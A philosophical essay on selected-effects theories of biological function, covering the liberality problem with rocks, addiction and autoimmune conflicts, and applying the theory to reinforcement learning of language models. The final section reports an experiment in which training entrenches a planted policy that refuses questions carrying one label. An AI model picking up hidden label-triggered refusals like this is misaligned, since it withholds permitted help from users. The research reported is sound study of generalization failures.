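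It is also unclear how much competition shapes the cortex of an animal with two healthy eyes. Wiesel reported that the stripes for the two eyes form even in a monkey raised in the dark, though kittens seem to need visual experience to develop them normally. Spontaneous activity could still drive competition in the dark. But when Lu, Laing and Olavarria (2021, *Blockade of retinal or cortical activity does not prevent the development of callosal patches*) blocked activity in one eye or in the visual cortex of young rats for several days, the patches of connections between the brain's hemispheres that normally accompany the stripes still developed. The effects of closing an eye may therefore exaggerate the role of competition in normal development.

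Garson admits that nobody knows how common neural selection is compared with construction. On his theory, this means we also don't know how often synapses acquire new direct functions. If Purves is right, most synapses that form through learning may have only derived functions.

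## Rocks that outlast other rocks

On Garson's theory, a synapse in a kitten's visual cortex can acquire a function by outlasting competing synapses because of what it does. In Kingsbury's example, waves wear away the softer rocks scattered on a beach and leave the harder ones. This looks like differential retention, but resisting erosion isn't the function of a rock's hardness, and a hard rock that erodes anyway hasn't malfunctioned.

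Philosophers call this the liberality problem, because the theory seems to assign functions too liberally. William Wimsatt gave a similar example in 1972, noting that stars might undergo a kind of selection, since smaller ones last longer. Tim Lewens pointed out that currents can collect small pebbles at one end of a beach and leave large ones elsewhere. He thought that our reasons for believing that natural selection creates functions apply equally to this kind of sorting, and that trying to separate real functions from "as-if" ones is probably a waste of time. This takes Garson's parity argument further than Garson wants. If Lewens is right, both a trained network's states and pebbles on a beach could easily have functions.

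Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, offers a theoretical definition of function, like the definition of water as H2O, and thinks it should broadly fit how scientists use the word. He denies that he is just protecting an intuition about rocks. Biologists attribute proper functions to hearts, to mental states such as jealousy, and to the V-formation of flying birds, but generally not to rocks, clouds or hurricanes. A rock without valuable minerals isn't malfunctioning, even if it disappoints a prospector.

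### From scattered rocks to a rock tumbler

In 2012, Garson gave Kingsbury two replies. The first was that his own theory is about biological functions, so it needn't cover rocks. The second, which he considered more important, was that scattered rocks are not a population, because one rock's erosion doesn't affect how fast the others erode, whereas competing synapses affect how long their neighbours last.

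Karen Neander then suggested piling the rocks up. When waves hit the pile, the rocks rub together, and the harder ones help wear down the softer ones. Now the rocks affect one another's chances of lasting, but their hardness still doesn't seem to have a function.

Garson answered with an idea from the philosopher John Matthewson. In a population, each member affects many others, not only its immediate neighbours. We can measure this by dividing the number of pairs that affect each other by the number of possible pairs. Garson applies the measure to ten rocks stacked in rows of four, three, two and one. Eighteen of the 45 possible pairs touch, so the pile scores 18 ÷ 45 = 0.4. The pile isn't a population if a population needs a score well above 0.5, though Garson concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The synapses on a muscle fibre in a newborn rat score close to 1, because several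 nerve cells connect to each fibre at birth and only one is still connected two weeks later, so one can succeed only if all the others fail.

The score depends heavily on which group we measure. A referee pointed out that a whole region of the hippocampus, with some 250,000 neurons of the main type, would score only about 0.08, far below the rocks. Garson replied that the relevant population is the much smaller group of synapses competing for one target. But a critic can also choose a smaller group of rocks. Roloff notes that a pile of three rocks in which every possible pair interacts has a score of 1.

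Other critics kept the larger group but imagined the rocks moving. Peter Schulte described rocks smashing into one another as they roll down a mountain. Conley imagined a machine shaking rocks in a roomy container until collisions had worn the softer ones to dust. Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, used stones small enough for every wave to lift and mix. In all these cases, almost any rock can strike any other, and the harder ones last longer. Garson now accepts that strong interconnection doesn't solve the problem.

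### What went wrong

Conley suspects that the mistake was to drop reproduction. Rocks don't reproduce, so a theory that requires reproduction excludes them even if they collide violently. Conley adds that if reproduction is part of what makes a collection a population, that would explain why biologists don't treat two interacting species as a single population.

Requiring reproduction still doesn't rule out every unwanted function. Mark Bedau argued in 1991 that clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, because they grow, split and pass on features of their structure. Yet a crystal that fails to split isn't malfunctioning. Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that clones ball bearings. By an accident of its design, smoother bearings are more likely to fall into gaps, where the machine duplicates them, so smooth bearings become more common. But their smoothness doesn't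 acquire the function of getting them into the gaps. Garson concludes that the traditional theory has a liberality problem too, and says that he meant the restriction to populations to help both theories.

This reply shows that copying is not enough for a function, but copying might still be necessary. Conley could require copying and add a condition that excludes the crystals and the bearings. The reply succeeds only if some such condition also excludes the rocks, because the copying requirement would then be redundant.

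Bourrat would rather accept that the hardness of rocks has a function. The function is uninteresting because selection without reproduction can't build anything complicated. The surviving rocks don't multiply, so a useful change in one of them couldn't spread and become the basis for further improvements. But Bourrat thinks an uninteresting function, or a very weak one, is still a function. He quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen, who wrote in 1989 that beaches are a product of natural selection. Granite contains grains of quartz and feldspar, and most beaches exist because the quartz lasts longer.

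Bourrat also accuses Garson of an arbitrary restriction of his own. Biologists have several concepts of a population, and many don't require the members to affect one another. Elliott Sober described two plants at the edge of a desert that struggle against each other only in the sense that one withstands drought better. In the simplest models in population genetics, no individual affects another's fitness. In many other models, individuals interact only with their neighbours, which was Garson's reason for disqualifying the pile of rocks.

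Garson concedes that he hadn't justified his choice, and now defends it by appealing to realism. Selected-effects theorists want functions to be facts about the world that don't depend on anyone's interests. If a population were simply all the animals of one species within some boundary, functions would depend on where someone drew that boundary. An ecologist who talks about the wolves of Idaho could equally have chosen northern Idaho or all of North America. But whether wolves affect one another's survival doesn't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

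This is a good reason to prefer interactions to lines on a map, but a weaker reply to Conley, because common descent doesn't depend on our interests either. In 2012, Garson listed shared history as a third way of defining a population, alongside boundaries and interactions. He saw no deep conflict between history and interactions, since a shared genealogy is one result of interacting. But a definition based on descent would exclude synapses, and realism alone gives us no reason to reject that definition.

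Schulte's diagnosis is the most favorable to Garson. It keeps retention and requires the members of a population to compete. In Schulte's sense, A competes with B if A does something that raises its own chances of lasting or reproducing and thereby lowers B's. When two hungry mice run for the same food pellet, the faster one feeds itself and thereby deprives the other. A mouse that falls off a ledge onto another harms it without competing, because the fall doesn't benefit the first mouse. Likewise, a hard rock doesn't compete with a soft one by grinding it down, since the hard rock gains nothing and even loses a little of itself.

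Garson changes Schulte's condition in two ways. First, he thinks competition requires a limited supply of something, so that what one animal takes is no longer there for another. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking meets Schulte's condition, because it harms the others by doing something that benefits itself, but it isn't competing with them. Second, Garson includes cooperation. Animals at a pool can make water easier for one another to get, for instance by driving off another species, and he thinks this binds them into a population just as competition does.

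### The 2024 definition

The definition that Garson reached still bases functions on differential reproduction or retention in a population. What is new is the account of a population, which has three parts:

1. The members are individuals of the same type.
2. They affect one another's prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing.
3. They do so because, by using some common resources, they affect one another's ability to use those resources.

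Kingsbury's scattered rocks fail the second condition. Rocks in a pile, a rockfall or a tumbler meet it but fail the third, because a rock that grinds down its neighbour isn't using anything that the neighbour also uses. The two mice meet all three. If the slower mouse starves, the faster one has outlasted a rival because of its speed, and getting food is a function of that speed. (It presumably had this function already.)

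These results depend on what counts as using a resource. Nobody has established that synapses in the visual cortex compete for a growth factor. If an active synapse triggers the removal of its silent neighbours without using up anything they need, the process looks uncomfortably like a hard rock grinding down a soft one. Garson could reasonably answer that the synapses compete for room on the target cell. The open eye's connections do expand into territory that the closed eye's connections have lost, and he already describes the synapses on a muscle fibre as competing for a single "slot".

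But if room is a resource, rocks can use it too. Suppose a beach has one sheltered hollow, just big enough for one rock. A round rock rolls into it and keeps the others out, and the waves wear the others away. The round rock has outlasted its rivals by taking a place that any of them could have taken, so its roundness seems to meet the definition. A synapse needs room only in the sense that it won't last without it, and the rock needs shelter in the same sense, so the objection that a rock doesn't use shelter because it doesn't need anything would apply to synapses too. Schaffner's bearings present a similar difficulty if each gap in the machine holds one bearing at a time. The 2024 definition therefore excludes the rocks that critics had described, but it probably doesn't exclude every case of this kind.

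### Two strains with unlimited food

The definition also excludes a case that biologists would normally call natural selection. In 1970 Richard Lewontin described two strains of bacteria growing in one tube with more food than they can use. Suppose each strain starts with 1,000 cells, strain A divides every 20 minutes, and strain B divides every 30. After three hours there are 512,000 cells of A and 64,000 of B, so A has gone from half of the total to 89%. But neither strain has affected the other's access to food, so they are not a population in Garson's sense, and whatever makes A divide faster does not gain a function from A's success.

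Garson already acknowledged this drawback in 2012, writing that the strains might as well be in separate tubes. That's true of how they grow, but it has an odd consequence for functions. If strain A has an enzyme that speeds up division, the enzyme can acquire a function when the food begins to run out and the two strains become a population, even though it is doing exactly what it did before.

The case also conflicts with Garson's 2024 claim that whenever the traditional theory gives a trait a function, his theory gives it the same one. The enzyme meets all the conditions of Buller's strong theory. It is hereditary, the strains share an environment, and A leaves more descendants because of what the enzyme does. Garson can avoid the conflict only by persuading traditional theorists to accept his account of populations too, as he thinks they should. They would then have to give up some functions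 they now recognise.

Ayala's bacteria raise a further problem. Streptomycin killed the cells that were not resistant, and it would have killed them however much food they had. But surviving the drug could become a function of resistance only if the cells were also sharing a limited supply of food, because otherwise they didn't form a population. Garson needs some way of excluding the rocks, but it is hard to see why the food supply should matter here.

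### Individuals of the same type

A crab and a wading bird may eat the same prey on a tidal flat, so each leaves less for the other. Roloff raised cases like this as an objection to Schulte, because biologists regard competing species as separate populations. The 2024 definition requires individuals to be of the same type, which is meant to prevent competing species from counting as one population.

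Dussault and Bouchard (2025), in *Generalized Selected Effects Functions and Ecology*, observe that Garson doesn't fully specify what a type is, though he treats belonging to the same species as the paradigm case. They needed a looser reading to test whether ecosystems could meet the definition, so they counted two ecosystems as the same type if they compete for the same resource, such as space. On that reading, the crab and the bird would also be the same type.

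They also take the definition to require rivals that exist at the same time. Over geological time, ecosystems dominated by flowering plants replaced ones dominated by conifers and their relatives. If the old and new ecosystems existed side by side and contended for the same ground, the process might qualify. If newer species replaced the older ones one at a time, there were never two rival ecosystems, and no ecosystem outlasted another in the required sense. (Gradient descent raises a similar question, because each update replaces the old weights.)

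The most recent reply to the requirement about types is Dussault's (2026) *Generalized Selected Effects Functions, the Liberality Problem, and Interspecific Competition*. Dussault argues that any reading of "same type" either is arbitrary or allows competition between species. The charge of arbitrariness is serious for Garson, because he makes the same charge against the copying requirement. Suppose some crabs survive a lean winter because their claws open shells faster than their rivals can. The claws explain the crabs' survival equally well whether the rivals are other crabs or birds.

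Garson could accept that competition between species creates functions. This seems less damaging than accepting functions for rocks, since biologists already attribute functions to the parts of crabs and birds. Dussault, however, regards such competition as a counterexample and proposes to exclude it by recognising only processes that involve "selection for service". The phrase suggests that an effect has to serve something to be a function. A rock's hardness would then have no function, even in the sheltered hollow. But we would need to explain what a synapse serves without using the idea of a function, since that is what the theory is supposed to explain.

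### The restriction to living things

Garson's 2012 definition of a function required selection "within a biological population". This would have excluded artificial neural networks, however long their training lasted. Later versions omit the word "biological", and the 2024 version refers only to a population.

The theory's wording changed more than its intended subject. When Garson first published a version without the word, he still described it as a theory of biological functions and said that a failure to cover artefacts would not count against it. In 2024, he said that biologists generally don't attribute proper functions to inanimate objects, "with the exception of artifacts", and that selection involving minds, such as the selection of artefacts, can create functions. A trained network is an artefact, so his reason for denying functions to rocks doesn't apply to it. But this doesn't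 settle whether a network's states get functions from training or only from the purposes of the people who built it.

Putting the word "biological" back would exclude rocks, stars, crystals and ball bearings without any need to define a resource. That would be harmless as a limit on the theory's subject. A theory of hearts doesn't have to cover bicycle pumps, and leaving them out doesn't show that they have no function. To conclude that selection can't create functions in machines, someone would need an argument that being alive makes a difference. By Garson's standard, being alive would have to affect whether selection can distinguish functions from accidents, explain why a thing exists, or allow it to malfunction. The dispute about rocks provides no such argument, and if someone found one, more training would not help a network overcome it.

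## Drug addiction and functions that conflict

In 1954 the neuroscientists James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would vigorously stimulate certain regions of their own brains with an electric current. Garson and Papineau report that later researchers got the same behaviour by stimulating only the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a small part of the midbrain. This stimulation doesn't help the rat survive or reproduce, but it reinforces the rat's behaviour much as food would, so on the generalized theory the behaviour acquires a function.

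Addictive drugs act on the same neurons. Garson suggested in 2012 that addiction creates new functions that conflict with older, evolved ones. The philosopher Harriet Fagerberg argued in 2022 that such conflicts are a reason to reject the theory.

### How drugs reinforce drug taking

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons use to signal to others. According to a widely accepted hypothesis, neurons in the ventral tegmental area release a burst of it when an animal gets an unexpected reward. The burst reaches the prefrontal cortex and the nucleus accumbens, a deeper region that influences what the animal does. There it seems to strengthen the synapses that helped produce the rewarded act, so the animal is more likely to repeat that act.

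Drugs such as cocaine, alcohol and nicotine trigger dopamine release whether or not the animal has obtained anything useful. In a toy model, the dopamine burst equals the reward minus the expected reward, and the expectation moves halfway towards the actual reward each time. Food worth 10 units then produces bursts of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the reinforcement fades as the animal learns what to expect. If a drug is equally rewarding but also releases 10 units of dopamine directly, the bursts are 20, 15, 12.5 and so on, and never fall below 10.

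Garson adds that some drugs release far more dopamine than food or sex, and that addicted people typically lose pleasure in things they used to enjoy. Drug taking therefore becomes more common and other behaviours less common, which is the differential reinforcement his theory requires. One function of drug taking is always to release dopamine, since this is how it is reinforced over other behaviours. Other functions vary from person to person. If someone kept drinking because it relieved social anxiety, relieving that anxiety is a function of that person's drinking, and Garson thinks knowing this would help in choosing a treatment.

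Like a rewarded lever press, the disposition to take the drug can gain a function even if the synapses behind it only grow stronger through use. The synapses don't have to compete with each other, and Garson admits nobody has established that they do in this case.

Garson also says that addiction gives new functions to the reward system, whose evolved function is to reinforce behaviours that bring things like food and sex. His theory doesn't seem to support this, because the drug reinforced drug taking over other behaviours but did not select this reward system over a rival one. The new function belongs to the disposition to take the drug, and the reward system keeps its evolved function.

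### Whether drug taking also inherits a function

Garson and Papineau use addiction to show that selection within a lifetime can create functions that don't derive from evolution. Operant conditioning normally produces behaviours that have brought biological rewards, so on Millikan's theory those behaviours inherit the function of bringing such rewards. Drugs "short-circuit" this mechanism. In effect, a second, "rogue" mechanism selects whatever releases dopamine. It usually goes unnoticed because it selects the same behaviours as the first, but with drugs the two mechanisms select different behaviours. Evolution did not design the rogue mechanism, so drug taking can't have inherited from it the function of obtaining the drug.

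Roloff replies that drug taking still has a derived function. Millikan requires only that a mechanism produce something in roughly the normal way, and dopamine strengthens synapses in an addict as it does in anyone else. The abnormality is in what released the dopamine. Roloff compares this to a coffee machine with no coffee in it, which makes no coffee but isn't broken.

This shows that drug taking has a derived function, but not that it has the same function on both theories. Its inherited functions would include bringing the animal something biologically rewarding, which it fails to do. According to Garson and Papineau, its function is to obtain the drug, and it succeeds. So addiction does distinguish the theories, as Garson and Papineau hoped. Anyone who accepts both direct and derived functions must therefore judge a single disposition by two standards, only one of which it meets.

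### Antibodies that attack the body

Autoimmune disease is a clearer example of conflict. Selection among B cells normally improves antibodies against foreign substances, but sometimes B cells multiply because they bind the body's own tissue. Fagerberg cites evidence that harmful antibodies in rheumatoid arthritis, lupus and type 1 diabetes arise through the same process of mutation and selection as useful ones.

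Such an antibody has the evolved function of binding foreign particles. Garson accepts that selection within the body can also give it the function of attacking healthy tissue. If it binds healthy tissue and nothing foreign, it does what selection among cells favoured and can't do what evolution favoured. (Binding the body's own tissue isn't always a failure, since some antibodies probably evolved to do so as a kind of housekeeping.)

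Both functions here belong to the antibody's binding site, whereas in addiction the reward system and the disposition to take a drug are different things. The antibody case therefore avoids the question of whether a synapse, a group of synapses or a whole network has the new function.

### Fagerberg's objection

Fagerberg was answering Garson's 2019 argument about disease. Many philosophers think every medical disorder involves a malfunction. Garson replied that addiction is a disorder in which the brain may be doing exactly what selection favoured, so a disorder needn't involve a malfunction.

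Fagerberg points out that a trait can perform one function while failing at another. Her example is the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain. According to one influential theory, it evolved to restrain inappropriate impulses, and people with damage there are more impulsive than people with damage elsewhere in the brain. Addiction changes this region, and addicted people also make worse decisions about things other than drugs. Suppose selection during addiction gave the region the function of contributing to drug taking. It would perform this new function partly by failing to restrain the impulse to take the drug, so the same effect would also be a failure to perform its evolved function.

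Fagerberg accepts that a trait can have several functions. A male fiddler crab uses its large claw both to impress others and to fight. A claw that looks impressive but grips weakly performs one function and fails at the other, but these are separate effects. In addiction, she argues, the failure to restrain impulses is part of how the region contributes to drug taking. Under the generalized theory, the region is then both working and not working, in the same sense of "working".

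She compares this to foot binding in nineteenth-century China. Binding made feet look dainty, as people intended, and in doing so kept them from doing what feet evolved to do. This case isn't puzzling, because a social purpose and a biological function are different kinds of thing. Fagerberg thinks that evolved functions and functions acquired within a lifetime also differ in kind, and that Garson creates the conflict by treating them as the same kind.

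She aims her conclusion at Garson's parity argument that any restriction on the traditional theory's scope would be arbitrary.

1. If both kinds of selection create the same kind of function, then a single effect of a single trait can be both functional and a malfunction.
2. A theory that keeps the two kinds of function apart avoids this.
3. Avoiding it is a principled reason to keep them apart.
4. So keeping them apart is not arbitrary, and the parity argument fails.

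Fagerberg adds that the parity argument never required a single theory in the first place. At most it shows that selection within a lifetime creates functions of some kind, which she accepts. The functions of artefacts also differ from accidents, explain features of the artefact and allow it to malfunction, yet in 2019 Garson said that they were a different sort of thing from biological functions. (This comparison has since lost some of its force, because in 2024 Garson allowed that selecting artefacts can create functions in his sense.)

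On Garson's theory, a cure can also cause a malfunction. If precise brain surgery cured someone's addiction, the brain would again do what it evolved to do, but it would malfunction on this theory because it could no longer do what selection favoured during the addiction. Likewise, the tumour cells that divide fastest leave the most descendants, so whatever makes them divide so fast has a function. A drug that made them behave like normal cells would then cause a malfunction. Fagerberg doubts that any biomedical researcher would describe a successful treatment this way.

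### Garson's replies

In 2024, Garson accepted that his theory allows functions to conflict and called such conflicts interesting and fruitful. He compared functions to beliefs. If a theory of how people form beliefs implied that someone could hold two contradictory beliefs, that would not count against the theory.

We already know that people can hold contradictory beliefs, so the comparison works only if functions can also conflict. Autoimmunity gives some reason to think they do. The evolved function of antibodies doesn't explain why a patient's body keeps producing large numbers of antibodies that attack its own tissue. Selection among B cells can explain this, because cells that bound the tissue left more descendants. Describing the disease only as a failure of the evolved function would leave out this selection.

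Garson also replies that the traditional theory has the same problem, because natural selection acts at several levels. A trait might be an adaptation for one effect at the individual level and for a contrary effect at the group level. His example comes from the biologist David Sloan Wilson, who describes how selection among individual water striders may favour sexually aggressive males, while selection among groups of these insects works against them.

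This example is weaker than Garson needs. If groups of water striders with fewer aggressive males do better, restraint may acquire a group-level function. But it doesn't follow that aggression acquires the function of producing restraint, because selecting against a trait is different from selecting it for a contrary effect. The water striders may therefore show two traits with opposed functions rather than one trait with contrary functions.

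Fagerberg's own examples support Garson's reply better. B cells and tumour cells reproduce and pass on their traits, so those traits can have direct functions on Millikan's theory without Garson's extension. An antibody that selection favoured for attacking healthy tissue therefore has contrary functions on Millikan's version of the traditional theory too. Fagerberg avoids this by stating the traditional theory in terms of effects that increased the fitness of an organism's ancestors. That excludes selection among cells, but the reason for excluding it would then have to be the conflict itself.

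### A trait's most immediate effect

Some apparent conflicts disappear if we describe functions more narrowly. Fagerberg and Garson later argued in *Proper Functions are Proximal Functions* that only a trait's most immediate selected effect is its function. On this view, the heart's function is to pump, and circulating blood is a function of the whole circulatory system, including the vessels. If more distant effects also counted as a trait's functions, we would have to say that healthy ovaries malfunction when blocked fallopian tubes prevent pregnancy.

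Fagerberg and Garson apply this to learning that goes wrong. A newly hatched gosling forms a lasting image of the first large moving thing it sees, then follows whatever matches the image. That thing is normally its mother, but the philosopher Jerome Wakefield imagines a gosling that sees a porcupine first. Wakefield thinks something in the gosling is malfunctioning, because the gosling would keep seeking a porcupine even with its mother nearby. Fagerberg and Garson disagree, because the imprinting mechanism performed its function when it recorded the first large moving thing. On Millikan's theory, the image even has the derived function of making the gosling follow the porcupine, although this is bad for the gosling.

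An addict's reward system may be similar. If its function is only to strengthen whatever synapses were active when dopamine arrived, it is working, and leading the animal to food is a further benefit it usually brings. This would remove the conflict Garson described between the reward system's evolved and acquired functions. It would not resolve the case of the antibody, because binding foreign particles and binding healthy tissue are equally immediate effects. It also would not resolve the case of the orbitofrontal cortex if restraining impulses is the most immediate thing the cortex evolved to do.

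### Whether "function" has changed its meaning

Millikan had accepted conflicts between functions well before this exchange. In one of her cases, which Garson cites, the phrase "pass the salt" has the direct function of getting a hearer to pass the salt. If someone says it sarcastically, it may also have a contrary derived function. A hearer who then passes the salt fulfills the phrase's direct function but not the speaker's wish. Her 2004 book *Varieties of Meaning* opens with a person trying not to blink, according to a LINGUIST List review, *Philosophy of Lang/Semantics*. There the opposed purposes belong to two things, the intention and the blink reflex, whereas both functions of "pass the salt" belong to the same words.

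Millikan kept a single meaning of "function" despite such conflicts, writing in 1989 that her definition covers organs, learned behaviours, words and artefacts "univocally". *Varieties of Meaning* goes further and denies any interesting theoretical line between biological and intentional purposes. *Purposes, Parts, and Persons* (2020) objects that even if intentions have biological functions, those functions may not be all that makes them purposeful. That may be a good reason to distinguish what a person intends from what the person's brain is for, but the objection doesn't apply to the antibody, which has no intentions.

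The exchange shows that functions acquired within a lifetime can clash with evolved ones, but not that "function" has changed its meaning. One act can fulfil one contract and breach another, though "contract" means the same in both cases. The antibody's two functions are both past effects that explain why selection favoured things of its kind, but the selection took place among different things. Whether the antibody is working therefore depends on which process of selection we mean. Garson himself wrote in 2012 that a structure could be dysfunctional relative to natural selection and functional relative to neural selection.

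Having to specify the process shows that functions have different origins. Fagerberg could say it also shows that there are two kinds of function, but functions can conflict and still be of the same kind, just as two contracts can.

She is right about Garson's argument from 2019, though. Although drug taking has acquired a function, something in an addict's brain may still be malfunctioning. Garson's theory also implies that some malfunctions shouldn't be repaired, such as that of the tumour cells that a drug has brought under control. The traditional theory has the same odd-sounding consequence. After a vasectomy, a tube can no longer carry sperm, as it evolved to do, but the patient wanted that result.

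Even if Fagerberg were right that there are two kinds of function, this would not support the timescale objection. She defines one kind as arising during an organism's development and the other as arising over evolution, but she separates them because they can conflict, not because one takes less time to arise. She also accepts that selection within a lifetime creates its own kind of function.

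## A language model rewarded for some of its answers

If we ask a language model the same question ten times, it may give several different answers, because it picks each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. Reinforcement learning scores these answers and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Skinner's phrase for a rat's learning, "selection in progress", seems to fit this training too. But the rat's lever press gained a function because it competed with the rat's other behaviours, so we need to know whether a model's answers also compete.

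### How the training works

Shao and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, in 2024. A policy is the set of probabilities a model gives to every possible answer to each prompt. According to *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), developers have used GRPO to train models such as DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the model writes ten answers. Five name Sydney, three Canberra and two Melbourne. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, so the average reward is 0.3. The program then works out each answer's advantage:

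advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

The standard deviation here is about 0.46. Each Canberra answer has an advantage of about 1.53, and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.65. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the Canberra answers and lowers that of the tokens in the rest.

The complete formula, which *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation* (2026) sets out, also limits how far the model can move. For each token, the program tries to maximise

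min(ratio × advantage, clipped ratio × advantage) − β × divergence,

averaged over all the tokens and answers. The ratio is the token's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, then once a rewarded token is 1.2 times as likely as before, making it likelier still adds nothing to the total. The divergence measures how far the model has moved from a fixed reference model, and β sets how heavily that counts.

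An older method compares each answer with a prediction made by a second network, called a critic. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that GRPO replaces the critic with the group's average, which saves memory. Each answer's advantage then depends explicitly on how the other answers in its group scored. If nine of the ten answers had been right, the advantage of a right answer would have been only 0.33. If all ten had been right, or all ten wrong, every advantage would have been zero. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that such a group provides no learning signal.

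The reward also resembles the antigen in selective theories of antibodies more than the antigen in instructive ones. In pretraining, the program supplies the token that the model should have predicted. Here it supplies only a number after the model has answered, and the number 0 doesn't contain the information that the capital is Canberra. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes a distinction between instructional learning, which follows a gradient towards a known objective, and selectional learning, which filters existing candidates. GRPO fits both descriptions, because the candidates exist before the program scores them and the update then follows a gradient.

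### From rewards to the replicator equation

Biologists use the replicator equation to describe how the make-up of a population changes when some types are fitter than others. In terms of answers and rewards,

change in an answer's share = its share × (its reward − the average reward).

An answer's share grows if its reward is above average, and it grows faster if the answer is already common. To apply this in steps, we multiply the change by a step size. With a step size of 0.5, the share of Sydney answers changes by 0.5 × 0.5 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.075, from 0.5 to 0.425. Canberra rises from 0.3 to 0.405, and Melbourne falls from 0.2 to 0.17.

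A simple learning rule that J. G. Cross proposed in 1973 produces the same numbers on average. When an answer earns a reward, its share moves a fraction of the remaining distance towards 1, and the other shares shrink by the same fraction. That fraction is the step times the reward. When an answer earns nothing, the shares stay the same. If the model answers "Canberra", that share jumps from 0.3 to 0.65, a gain of 0.35. This happens 30% of the time, so the average gain is 0.105, as in the replicator equation. In *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, Börgers and Sarin (1997) proved that a learning process of this general kind converges to the replicator equation as time becomes continuous. They described the result as a "non-biological interpretation of evolutionary game theory". In the working-paper version, they specify that the result holds only under certain conditions.

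Language models don't use Cross's rule. A network computes a score for each option, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training changes the scores. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, compared two ways of doing this. In the simplest case, where every option has a score of its own, the plain gradient changes each score by

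step × share × (reward − average reward).

To get the replicator equation, we have to leave out the share and change each score by

step × (reward − average reward).

This second rule follows from the natural gradient, which measures the size of an update by how much it changes the probabilities rather than the scores. With a step of 0.5, it gives shares of about 0.419, 0.414 and 0.167, and it matches the replicator equation more closely as the steps get smaller. The plain gradient gives quite different results.

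| Answer | Reward | Share before | Replicator equation | Plain softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0 | 0.5 | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.3 | 0.405 | 0.336 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.196 |

Sydney and Melbourne are equally wrong answers, so each loses 15% of its share under the replicator equation. Under the plain gradient, Sydney loses about 6% of its share and Melbourne 2%, because Sydney was more common.

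The replicator equation and the plain gradient also treat right answers differently, and this difference is more troubling for functions. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, proved that when several options are tied for best, the plain gradient increases the lead of whichever was more common at the start. Suppose two wordings of the right answer have shares of 0.6 and 0.1, and a wrong answer has 0.3. After one step of size 0.5, the replicator equation gives the two wordings 0.69 and 0.115. The plain gradient gives them about 0.639 and 0.099, so the rarer wording loses share even though it earned more than the average reward.

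Both wordings earned the same reward, so a difference in their effects can't explain this. The more common wording was just more likely at the start. So when training makes a phrase more common, we can't conclude that the phrase has a function that the alternatives lacked. We also need to know that it became more common because of some effect it had.

GRPO is closer to the plain gradient than to the replicator equation, because the model learns only from answers it actually writes, and common answers turn up more often. To follow the replicator equation, the program would have to correct for this by dividing by each answer's probability. An answer that turns up once in a hundred times would then count a hundred times as much when it did. Morrill, Bowling and colleagues (2022), in *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that this correction makes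 the updates more erratic, while in the plain gradient it cancels out. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation is another departure from the equation. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant without it, which leaves just the reward minus the average.)

An action that has become rare can also be slow to recover when it becomes the better choice. Hennes and colleagues give the example of a matching game in which the opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time tails becomes the better choice, the player rarely chooses it, so the plain gradient multiplies its gains by the tiny probability of choosing it.

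Even an exact match with the replicator equation would not prove that answers compete. Lewontin's two strains of bacteria, which grow in one tube with unlimited food, fit the equation exactly if we treat their growth rates as rewards. But neither strain affects the other, and Garson denies that they form a population.

### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas and colleagues also trained a real model, in an experiment small enough to see what the reward selected. They first used 375 multiple-choice questions, each labeled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", to teach Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, two ways of responding. In one, the model begins with "I am Alice", answers correctly if the label is A, and refuses if it is B. In the other, it begins with "I am Bob" and does the reverse. After this preparation, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise, whatever the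 label.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning with 480 prompts, all labelled A. They rewarded the model for correct answers but not for its choice of name. The model soon answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the original model's 65%. When the same questions were labelled B, its accuracy fell from 40% to zero.

When the researchers trained the prepared model on questions labelled B instead, Bob won. Changing which act earns a rat food distinguishes selection from drift in the same way. The researchers got similar results with other models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and when the two policies differed in the language they reasoned in, English or Chinese, instead of in their names.

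The selected-effects theory gives a clear account of Alice. The disposition to answer as Alice became dominant because it produced correct answers to questions labelled A, so producing those answers is its function. Saying "I am Alice" is a side effect, since the reward ignored the name. Refusing questions labelled B is also a side effect, which became universal because it belonged to the same policy as the correct answers, just as the polar bear's coat is heavy because selection favored warm coats and warm coats are heavy. The disposition fails to perform its function when the model gives a wrong letter to a question labelled A, but it isn't malfunctioning when the model refuses a question labelled B, even if the model's makers dislike the refusal.

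The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can select between policies, but the researchers had planted two policies that were easy to tell apart. They say the setup may not resemble how ordinary models fail to generalise. A model trained in the usual way might not have distinct policies to select between.

### Do the answers form a population?

No published work seems to test this kind of training against Garson's 2024 definition of a population, so the argument here is new. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) offers the nearest published comparison. It suggests picturing the strengths of a model's responses as the proportions of individuals in a population, with success corresponding to fitness. This explains why the mathematics is similar, but it doesn't make the responses a population.

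Garson requires individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects by using common resources. The answers themselves are poor candidates. The program discards them after the update, so none of them lasts, and a long answer may never occur again word for word. What can last is a disposition to answer in a certain way, such as naming Canberra or answering as Alice. (Someone who agrees with Millikan that repeated behaviours are copies could give the answers direct functions without mentioning dispositions.)
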